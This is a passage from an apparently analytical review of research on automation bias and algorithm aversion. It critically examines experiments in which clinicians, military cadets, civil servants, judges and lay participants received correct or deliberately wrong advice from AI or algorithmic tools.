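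She found four studies that reported the measure, with rates between 6% and 11% of cases. In Friedman (1999), doctors using diagnostic software lost the right diagnosis in 6% of cases and gained it in 12%. In Berner (2003), they lost it in 21 of 272 cases, or 8%. Westbrook (2005) found that clinicians changed right answers to wrong ones in 7% of cases, though the share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%. The highest rate, 11%, was in McKibbon (2006), which let doctors choose their own electronic information sources. Some of those doctors may have misread a correct source rather than trusted a wrong recommendation.

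The measure has two weaknesses of its own. These studies had no control group, and people sometimes change a right answer simply because they are looking at a case for the second time. Goddard left the results out of her meta-analysis for this reason. The percentages also depend on how often the advice is wrong, so similar rates can come from very different behaviour. Suppose doctors start out right in 70% of the cases where the software is wrong. If the software is wrong in 20% of cases, its advice can mislead them in 14 cases out of 100, and a rate of 7% means they gave in half the time. If it is wrong in 60% of cases, it can mislead them in 42 cases out of 100, and the same 7% means they gave in only one time in six.

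Goddard noted that hardly any of the healthcare studies reported how accurate the software was. In her own experiment, she fixed the accuracy in advance and asked general practitioners what they would prescribe for written cases, before and after seeing advice. Wrong advice led a significant number to abandon correct prescriptions.

Rosbach and colleagues note that their own rate of about 7% falls within Goddard's range. They also divided by all cases, so this is weaker confirmation than it looks. They counted an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of DNA test needs at least that much tumour. An expert who estimated 26% the first time and 24% two weeks later could therefore go from right to wrong with almost no change in the estimate. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so it is unclear how many of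 these reversals would have happened anyway.

The advice was more realistic than in most of these experiments because Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI model and the errors were its own. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's prediction nearly as much weight as their own earlier judgment. The researchers call this anchoring bias, but the weight alone does not show that the experts relied on the AI too much.

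### Mammograms with planted errors

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

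| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Goddard compared wrong advice with no advice, whereas Dratsch and colleagues compared it with right advice, so their gap includes the benefit of right advice as well as the harm of wrong advice. For example, if a doctor is right 70% of the time alone, 90% with right advice and 60% with wrong advice, the harm is 10 points by Goddard's comparison and 30 by theirs. Without an unaided condition, we can't tell how much of the 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists was harm.

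The review also warns against applying the percentages to clinical practice, because the system was simulated. Its suggestions were all correct at first and then wrong 30% of the time, which might mislead people more or less than a real product would.

### Doctors with wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan ran between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

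Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the control group. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These doctors also ranked the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5% for the control group.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in those three, the reasoning score on them fell by about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The rest never saw the errors, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. As in the mammography experiment, the comparison group received correct advice. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT and no group of doctors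 without the training, so it cannot show whether the flawed version was worse than no ChatGPT at all or whether the training helped.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, reports a second trial, in which 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. For every doctor, three recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

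The paper presents the lights as a behavioural nudge that makes doctors more careful. But the rating was an average from three different language models, so a red light also showed the doctor that other models had rated the answer poorly. Some or all of the gain may have come from that extra information. Because every doctor received the same wrong advice, the trial measures how well the warning worked but not how much the errors had worsened doctors' performance.

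### How far the results agree

The experiments agree fairly well on the direction of the effect, but less well on its size. Clinicians nearly always do worse with wrong advice than with right advice or none. Goddard mentions an exception, a study of antibody identification in which people improved even with inappropriate advice.

| Experiment | Wrong advice compared with | Errors in the comparison | Errors with wrong advice |
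|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard's four pooled studies | No advice | 42% | 54% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | Right advice | 20% | 80% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | Right advice | 18% | 55% |
| The 2025 ChatGPT trial, first-choice diagnosis | Right advice | 10% | 24% (half of the advice was right) |

Much of the variation probably comes from the choice of comparison and the number of planted errors. The difficulty of checking the advice may matter too. Lyell and Coiera proposed this to explain why automation bias also appears in people with only one task. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education and AI, cites evidence that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. A radiologist who doubts a suggested rating can only look at the same image again, whereas the students in the flight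 simulator could check a gauge.

The same review describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which the researchers did measure unaided performance. Wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice raised the probability of a right decision "by a factor of ten". That must refer to the odds, since a probability cannot rise tenfold from a baseline above 10%. In *The role of computerized diagnostic proposals*, 30 hospital fellows read 100 ECGs, first without a computer diagnosis, then with one that was wrong half the time, and finally with four, only one of which was correct. The proposals raised their accuracy overall.

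Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases or stored images, where a mistake harms nobody. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) similarly notes that most randomised studies of language models have used fixed text cases or structured tasks. Evidence from the clinic is scarce and harder to interpret. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a false computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. The study confirms that wrong advice can affect patients' treatment, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how often the clinicians would have made the same mistake alone.

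By contrast, a 2026 trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, offers some evidence that doctors do not copy a chatbot's advice wholesale. It compared doctors' notes from real consultations with and without an assessment prepared by a chatbot. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart (P = 0.81), which the paper calls "compelling evidence" that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. But the assessments contained no planted errors, and if the chatbot was usually right, a doctor who copied it would have written much the same note as one who reasoned independently. The result therefore cannot show what those doctors would have done with wrong advice.

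### Experience and time pressure

Experienced clinicians are usually less susceptible to wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, experience made a difference mainly when the suggestion was wrong, since the three groups did almost equally well when it was right. Even very experienced radiologists incorrectly rated more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. In the pathology study, experts relied less on the AI if they had more years in the field or had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

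Goddard's review found that inexperienced users were more prone to over-reliance but also gained the most from decision support overall, so relying less can also have drawbacks. Researchers cannot assign experience at random, and senior doctors may also differ from juniors in age, specialty and attitude to computers. In the 1998 cockpit study, by contrast, the more experienced pilots made more omission errors, so the medical result may not carry over to tasks that are mostly monitoring.

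The evidence on time pressure is weaker. In theory, people in a hurry should rely more on an aid because they have less attention to spare for checking it. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it. In their own experiment, the pathology experts assessed half of the images under a time limit. They moved further towards the AI's predictions when rushed, but they did not change right answers to wrong ones more often. When they did make such changes, their new estimates were further from the truth than those made without a time limit. A rate of 7% in 560 assessments is only about 40 changed answers, split between the two conditions, so a few large mistakes could account for that difference.

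## Cadets, civil servants and judges: larger samples and real decision-makers

The medical experiments tested professionals, but rarely many more than a hundred at a time. Political scientists, economists and legal scholars have studied larger groups, including people a government might appoint to oversee an AI system, such as army cadets, civil servants and judges. Their results are more mixed than the medical ones, partly because many of these studies measured something other than automation bias.

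### Nine thousand people and a hard task

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, a preregistered study of 9,000 adults in nine countries across North America, Europe, Asia and Australia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's by checking its features. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones. In each real round, they had seven or ten seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly.

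After giving a first answer, participants usually saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. The experimenters randomised all of this, along with whether the recommendation was right. In about one round in nine, participants got no recommendation and could not change their answer.

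Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn scored everyone on an index of AI background, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with no background, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16% at the top of the scale. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and those with the most knowledge trust it about the right amount.

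The curve can't show which group relied on the AI too much, because a changed answer counts the same whether the advice was right or wrong. The evidence for the drop at the highest scores is also weak. The published coefficients imply that the 16% belongs to an index score of 1, which no participant reached. At the highest actual score, 0.86, the model predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The model's curve peaks at about 0.42, but three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The raw averages peak much earlier, near the mean score of 0.22, so the shape depends a good deal on the analysis.

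One supplementary result comes closer to measuring automation bias. It shows how often participants improved an answer when they changed it to match the advice. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, around 50% of these changes were improvements for those with little AI background, which means following the advice did as much harm as good. The share rose to nearly 70% for those with a lot of AI background.

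A more basic problem is that many participants could hardly do the task. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, where guessing would have produced 2.5, even though they had no time limit and a clear view of the aircraft. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a recommendation from a well-tested system. Many also seem to have been unable to check the advice against the picture, so following it was not necessarily automation bias.

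### West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn defended their choice of participants by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of job, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. They later tested that assumption at the US Military Academy at West Point. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course in May 2025, and 236 of them completed the same experiment for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25.

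The researchers measured automation bias using only AI advice in the five easier rounds. In the harder rounds, one of the aircraft's three identifying features was completely hidden, so participants could not have checked the advice. Following a wrong recommendation is therefore a more convincing sign of bias in the easier rounds, where they could check it.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
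| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Predicted rate when the AI was wrong (95% confidence interval) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) |

The 9.0% and 3.9% understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the advice was right in about half of those rounds. The predicted rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets are more useful. They come from a logit regression on the 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for attitudes to AI, AI background, practice accuracy, age and sex. The coefficient for being a cadet was −0.94 (standard error 0.37), which means the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 61% lower than the public's (95% confidence interval 19% to 81% lower).

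Even these rates probably understate how easily people gave in. Judging by the counts, they seem to include rounds in which the person had already chosen the wrong answer alone, and so had no right answer to give up. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, members of the public abandoned a right answer about 35% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and cadets about 11% of the time. By this rough calculation, the gap between the groups is wider than in the published figures.

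The gap is harder to explain. The cadets were much better at the task, and people who can see the answer for themselves have less reason to accept a wrong one. Adjusting for practice accuracy should have removed some of this difference, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also studied at a single American institution, while the comparison group came from nine countries. About 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the comparison group. The cadets took the test three years later, when chatbots had made AI far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the surveys are still comparable because the task does not depend on technical knowledge.

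Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education in AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and AI background did not predict errors in the regression. The result also rests on only 20 errors by cadets.

Alternatively, cadets may simply dislike changing their minds. They changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, and in both cases less often than the public did. (The overall rates are 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public in the paper's text, but 14% and 23% in its tables.) But cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, so they were not ignoring advice altogether.

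Stubbornness would also make people reject right advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups did so in about 45% of rounds, but the figures don't support their conclusion that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. Only about half of the rounds had right advice, so 45% of all rounds is roughly nine in ten of the rounds with right advice. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it, so a cadet whose first answer already matched the right advice seems to count as having rejected it. The study is reasonable evidence that these future officers resisted wrong advice better than young members of the public, but not that they made better use of the AI overall.

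### Dutch civil servants and selective adherence

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments. The first two had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 serving civil servants. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about that teacher. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In all three experiments, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert.

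Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe this as finding no automation bias, but they tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a person, which is closer to a test of algorithm appreciation. If participants had ignored the conflicting evidence half the time for both advisers, the experiment would have shown no difference, even though participants were over-relying on both. The three experiments are good evidence against a special deference to algorithms in this task, but they don't show that civil servants would check an algorithm's output properly.

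Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also suspected that people show "selective adherence", following advice when it fits a stereotype. In the second experiment, they varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This happened with both human and algorithmic advice, with no significant difference between them.

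Selective adherence appeared in only one of the two experiments that tested for it. It did not appear in the third experiment, which was the larger of the two and whose participants, civil servants, most resembled real overseers.

The researchers think a scandal explains the difference. Shortly before the third experiment, it emerged that Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, in part because they relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. Alternatively, civil servants may have been less prone to selective adherence all along, or the earlier finding may have been a fluke. Repeating the experiment with civil servants in a country without a recent scandal would help separate these explanations.

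If selective adherence does occur, it is easy to overlook. Suppose officials accept 60% of an algorithm's negative predictions about one group and 40% about another of the same size. Their overall acceptance rate is 50%, the same as if they had accepted half the predictions about each group.

### Nine studies against four

Results on automation bias point in different directions. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed studies of AI assistance in data analysis, many of them on systems that explain their recommendations. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not.

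Ziadeh and Knoche then looked at who took part in the studies. In five of the studies that found the bias, the participants were crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others recruited experts but gave them tasks unlike their usual work. Three more tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on the kind of task they do in their work. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in earlier research may have come from participants who had no incentive to check the AI's advice.

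The tally's groups add up to ten studies instead of nine, and its list of nine cites one study twice. But even a correct count would not be much more informative, because it would give a study of 20 people the same weight as a study of 2,000 and would not show how large the bias was in either. A study that "did not find" automation bias may have been too small to detect it. If the bias were equally strong in all 13 studies and each had a 70% chance of detecting it, we would expect about nine to find it and four to miss it, so the tally could have arisen without any real disagreement between the studies. Publication bias could also raise the number of positive studies.

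The difference between experts and crowd workers is more interesting but has the same weakness. Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, so studies of them are often small and more likely to miss a real effect. The tasks also differed. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked for predictions, such as whether someone would reoffend, which participants cannot check against the facts. To separate the effect of expertise from that of the task, researchers would have to give both groups the same advice on the same cases. Incentives probably matter, but the medical experiments show that experts doing familiar work can still follow wrong advice.

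### Judges with risk scores

Judges have good reason to take their decisions seriously, and in many American courts they already receive algorithmic advice. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for example, combines nine factors into a score of the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit an offence before trial. Judges can disregard it. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review studies of such tools and conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions.

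The strongest evidence comes from the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, which Imai and colleagues analysed in 2023 and Ben-Michael and colleagues in 2025. Judges who received the PSA's recommendation decided in line with it 70% of the time. Their decisions did not differ significantly from those of judges without it in either false negatives (treating someone as low-risk who goes on to offend) or false positives (treating someone as high-risk who would not). The result was the same across gender and race.

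The 70% includes many decisions that judges would have made without the score, so it doesn't measure how many decisions the score determined. If judges who never saw the recommendation agreed with it in 68% of cases, seeing it would have changed about 2% of decisions on balance.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the trial reasonably powered. Each group had half of the cases and the outcome occurs about 30% of the time, so the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points but could easily have missed a difference of three. The trial therefore makes a large average effect unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

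Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges working alone. Following the recommendations would have led to more mistakes, in particular by requiring cash bail more often from people who would not have reoffended. This makes the null result more informative about over-reliance. If the judges had simply adopted the recommendations, their decisions should have become worse, and there was no clear sign that they did.

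Other evidence is weaker. Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies in 2019 and found that risk tools were associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). An odds ratio of 0.63 would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to 39%, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both reductions small. More importantly, over half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts that adopt a risk score often introduce other reforms too, so some of the change in decisions after adoption may be due to those reforms. Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles in 2024 and found little evidence that the tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently, but they too complained of a shortage of good studies.

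Participants in laboratory studies of the same kind of prediction also made limited use of advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found in 2019 that people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw an algorithm's assessment predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The participants were not judges, and predicting whether someone will reoffend is only part of a judge's job. A judge who passes a long sentence on a low-risk offender may accept the prediction and still want to punish a serious crime.

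Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 study of sentencing in Virginia found that the influence of the recommendations declined over time, so judges did not seem to become complacent as they got used to the tool. In the flight-simulator and monitoring research, by contrast, reliable automation led people to check less. The difference may be that judges learn to ignore a score that seems crude to them, whereas pilots see an aid get almost everything right. Most of these risk tools are simple formulas. A systematic review of six pretrial tools found that when they compare a randomly chosen person who reoffends or misses court with one who does not, they rank the first as riskier only 64% to 73% of the time. A more accurate or more persuasive AI might have more influence.

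### Why an average can hide over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should ease fears of automation bias among lawyers. The evidence does count against the idea that judges routinely rubber-stamp the scores, but an overseer who often overrides an algorithm can still follow it when it is wrong.

Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Three judges each follow 700 and override 300.

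| How the judge chooses what to override | Wrong recommendations followed | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Uses good evidence about the case | 10 | 210 |
| Chooses at random | 70 | 270 |
| Responds to misleading details | 95 | 295 |

All three judges have the same 70% adherence rate, but the one who responds to misleading details follows nearly every wrong recommendation and rejects the most correct ones. This judge both over-relies and under-relies on the recommendations, and a court that looked only at the adherence rate would miss both problems.

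Real judges seem to vary in this way. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from the recommendations partly along racial lines, giving black offenders longer sentences. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that American judges typically make decisions worse when they depart from algorithmic advice. It also cites evidence that police officers have followed incorrect advice from algorithms even when their job was to oversee the algorithms and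 they were free to ignore the advice.

Over-reliance is hard to observe in court records. If a judge follows a recommendation to detain someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have offended if released, so the records show when leniency turned out badly but not when detention was unnecessary. Angelova and colleagues partly got around this problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom are more lenient than others. Even then, a low-risk defendant who reoffends does not prove that the risk score was wrong, because the score is a probability. Automation bias is easier to study when experimenters plant an error that participants could have noticed.

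An average also combines easy cases with close ones. Most judges will release a first-time shoplifter and detain a defendant who has threatened a witness, whatever the score, so the score is likely to have most of its influence in the cases in between. According to Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Albright found that in such marginal bail cases in Kentucky, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely. That would raise a 40% chance of leniency to 60%. If one case in ten were marginal, leniency would rise by two percentage points overall, which a trial the size of the PSA study would probably miss. Albright's result shows that recommendations can influence judges, but not that they make judges' decisions worse, since a lenient recommendation may well be right.

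Albright suggests that judges follow the recommendation because doing so reduces the blame they get if the decision turns out badly. Ozer and colleagues tested whether the public assigns blame that way. Their participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Judges who had followed an algorithm's advice got no less blame than judges who had decided alone. In the first experiment they got slightly more, by about 9% of the scale, but this difference was not significant in the second. Rejecting the algorithm's advice didn't make much difference either. Judges may still follow a score out of fear of blame, because they may misjudge how the public would react. The experiments measured what respondents thought of a fictional judge, not what real judges expected.

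*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that social accountability has reduced automation bias in earlier research, and that this may also matter for judges, who work in public and are sometimes elected. In the cockpit experiments, however, accountability helped students but not professional pilots. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also examines real decisions at a child-maltreatment hotline, where a technical fault had given some calls the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. They had other information about each call and used it at least some of the time. This is more direct evidence about oversight than an adherence rate because it compares staff decisions when the score was right and when it was wrong, though it does not show that staff caught every error.

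## Do people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err?

The hotline staff who rejected faulty risk scores were right to do so. Algorithm aversion is the same behaviour when it leads to worse decisions. In the best-known study, *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) argued that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Their experiments leave little doubt that people choose a forecasting model less often once they have seen its results, but the comparison with human mistakes is much less certain.

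### Five studies with a paid choice

In Study 1, 361 people at a Wharton School laboratory acted as admissions officers for an MBA programme. They used facts about real past students, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast each student's percentile rank in the class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Before the paid part, one group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and the true results. A second group made its own 15 forecasts and saw the true results, a third saw both sets of forecasts and the results, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten new students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

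Study 3b used the same four groups with a different task. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 1,036 people forecast where US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They had ten practice forecasts and one paid forecast.

| What participants saw before choosing | Chose the model, Study 1 | Chose the model, Study 3b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts and the results | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
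| The model's forecasts and the results | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

These counts come from two tutorials that reanalyse the data Dietvorst and colleagues posted online. *An example data analysis* covers Study 1 and *Reproducing the original findings* covers Study 3b, and both match the published results. The second also reports that statcheck, a program that looks for reported statistics that contradict each other, found none in the whole article. So the arithmetic is sound, but a reanalysis of old data can't show whether new participants would behave the same way.

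In Study 1, seeing the model's results lowered the share of participants who chose it from 64% to 24%, a drop of 40 percentage points (95% confidence interval 30 to 49). In Study 3b, the share fell from 57% to 43%, a drop of about 14 points (8 to 21). Participants' choices did not change significantly in either study after they saw their own mistakes.

Of the other three studies, Study 2 showed all 206 participants both sets of results and varied only the payment rule, so it can't show whether seeing errors changed anyone's choice. Study 3a was a first run of the airline task with 410 people. In Study 4, 354 people did the admissions task but chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Those who had seen the model's results again chose it less often, so attachment to one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation.

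Dietvorst and colleagues say in a footnote that they ran Study 3b because some similar studies before Study 3a had produced weaker results. Those earlier studies are not among the five, so the published effects may be somewhat too large on average. Study 3b is probably the best guide to the size of the effect, since it repeated an existing procedure with a large sample size fixed in advance.

### Was it a mistake to reject the model?

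The model outperformed the participants in all five studies, so people would have earned more on average by choosing it. In Study 1, however, its advantage was fairly small. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 with the model and $1.38 with their own forecasts. The standard deviation of the difference was $1.52, so many people would have done as well or better with their own forecasts.

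People who had not seen the model's results also expected far too much of it. The control group in Study 1 thought 47% of the model's forecasts would fall within five percentiles of the truth, but judging by the bonuses, only about 18% did. Anyone who saw the results had good reason to think less of the model. Those who saw only the model's results learned nothing comparable about their own accuracy. They estimated that the model would be close 28% of the time and that they would be close 33% of the time, so it made sense for them to bet on themselves.

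The choices of people who saw both sets of results are harder to defend. In Study 1, they gave the model slightly better odds than themselves (37% against 32%), yet 77% chose their own forecasts. In Study 3b, the model's average error was about half of theirs, and about 90% of them had seen it do better in the practice rounds. They also reported more confidence in the model than in themselves (3.36 against 2.90 on a five-point scale), but 58% still chose their own forecasts. The mismatch is more striking because they answered these questions after making their choice, when they might have wanted to justify it.

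People may abandon the model partly because they prefer their own judgment when the two options seem about equally good. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Before seeing any results, people tended to trust the model more, enough to overcome this preference. The feedback reduced or removed their extra confidence in the model.

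None of this shows that people forgive humans more readily for the same mistake, because the humans and the model never made the same mistakes. People also expected more of the model to begin with. The control group in Study 3b expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17 right, when the true figures were 6 and 2. Among those who had seen both perform, the estimates were 16 and 9, both lower by nearly half. The confidence ratings do support Dietvorst and colleagues, since people who had seen the model's results had less confidence in it, while confidence in the human hardly differed. Whether people seem to have reacted more harshly to the model therefore depends on which measure we use.

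### How the finding became a general dislike

In both studies in the table, most people who had not seen the model perform chose it over their own judgment. Later papers often cite the research as if it had found a general reluctance to use algorithms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) defines algorithm aversion as such a reluctance and cites Dietvorst and colleagues for the suggestion that users want perfect predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues tested one version of that idea, that people choose a human because they think a human is more likely to be exactly right, but participants in every group thought the model was more likely to be. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) cites the same study as an example of the view that people prefer dealing with a human or dislike dealing with a machine. That view doesn't fit well with the control group, in which 65% chose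 the machine.

This confusion comes partly from the original article. Its summary uses "algorithm aversion" for the broad tendency to choose human forecasters over better algorithms, before presenting the narrower finding about what happens after people see an algorithm perform. The general discussion concludes that people will be biased against algorithms whenever errors are likely, as they are in nearly all forecasting. But in Study 3b, more than 40% of those who had seen the model err still chose it.

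### Evidence that people punish algorithms more

The idea that people expect machines to be perfect is older than the term "algorithm aversion". Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments in which nearly 275 students looked for targets in images and could rely on an automated aid or a human one. The students said they preferred the automated aid, but they were more likely to disregard it than the human aid when they should have used it. They also tended to rely on themselves over either aid. To explain why the students' behavior didn't match their stated preference, the researchers assumed that people hold a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines don't make mistakes. This would explain why errors reduce reliance on an automated aid more than on a human one, but the researchers inferred the expectation from the results, which could have other explanations.

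In *To err is human, not algorithmic*, Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021) asked people to read about a man who was wrongly turned down for a job or a mortgage, and attributed the same error to either a human or an algorithm. Among the 709 people analysed, those who read about the algorithm found the error less acceptable (2.59 against 2.81 on a five-point scale, or about 0.35 standard deviations) and felt slightly more negative about the error's consequences. They were also less willing to forgive the algorithm than the human, but they blamed it less (3.38 against 3.81) and held it less accountable.

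The largest difference was that people agreed more strongly that the company should stop using the algorithm than that it should fire the human (3.38 against 2.44). But firing is a harsher penalty, because the person loses their livelihood. The two groups gave almost the same answer when asked whether they would keep using the company, which is a more comparable question. Participants also made no decisions of their own, so the study shows that people feel differently about algorithmic and human errors, but it does not show that they rely less on an algorithm after it errs.

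Renier and colleagues also describe a more direct test, Prahl and Van Swol's *Understanding algorithm aversion* (2017). Participants made 14 forecasts about the running of operating theatres, with advice from either a computer or a human. The advice was good until the sixth forecast, when everyone received bad advice. Afterwards, people who thought the advice came from a computer reduced their use of it more than those who thought it came from a human. Prahl and Van Swol found no general preference for human advice, so their result supports the narrow claim that people react more strongly to an algorithm's errors, but not the broad claim that they dislike algorithms. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a fair comparison, because both advisers made the same mistake and participants had to decide how far to use the advice.

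### Experiments that found no extra penalty

Schultze and Darrah (2025), in *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, note that judge–adviser experiments rarely find algorithm aversion, possibly because few of them show participants that the algorithm is good but imperfect. In a preregistered experiment that gave participants this feedback, they expected to find aversion and then test a remedy for it, but found algorithm appreciation instead. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, report the same result from two preregistered and well-powered studies, one of which appears to be the 2025 experiment. All participants saw identical advice, and those who thought it came from an algorithm discounted it less. Participants did not give more weight to advice described as a combination of human and algorithmic judgment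 than to purely algorithmic advice.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people who know an algorithm is imperfect will generally prefer a human adviser. The researchers had predicted the opposite, so they are unlikely to have biased the analysis toward this result. But both reports are conference abstracts, which give neither the sample sizes nor the size of the difference.

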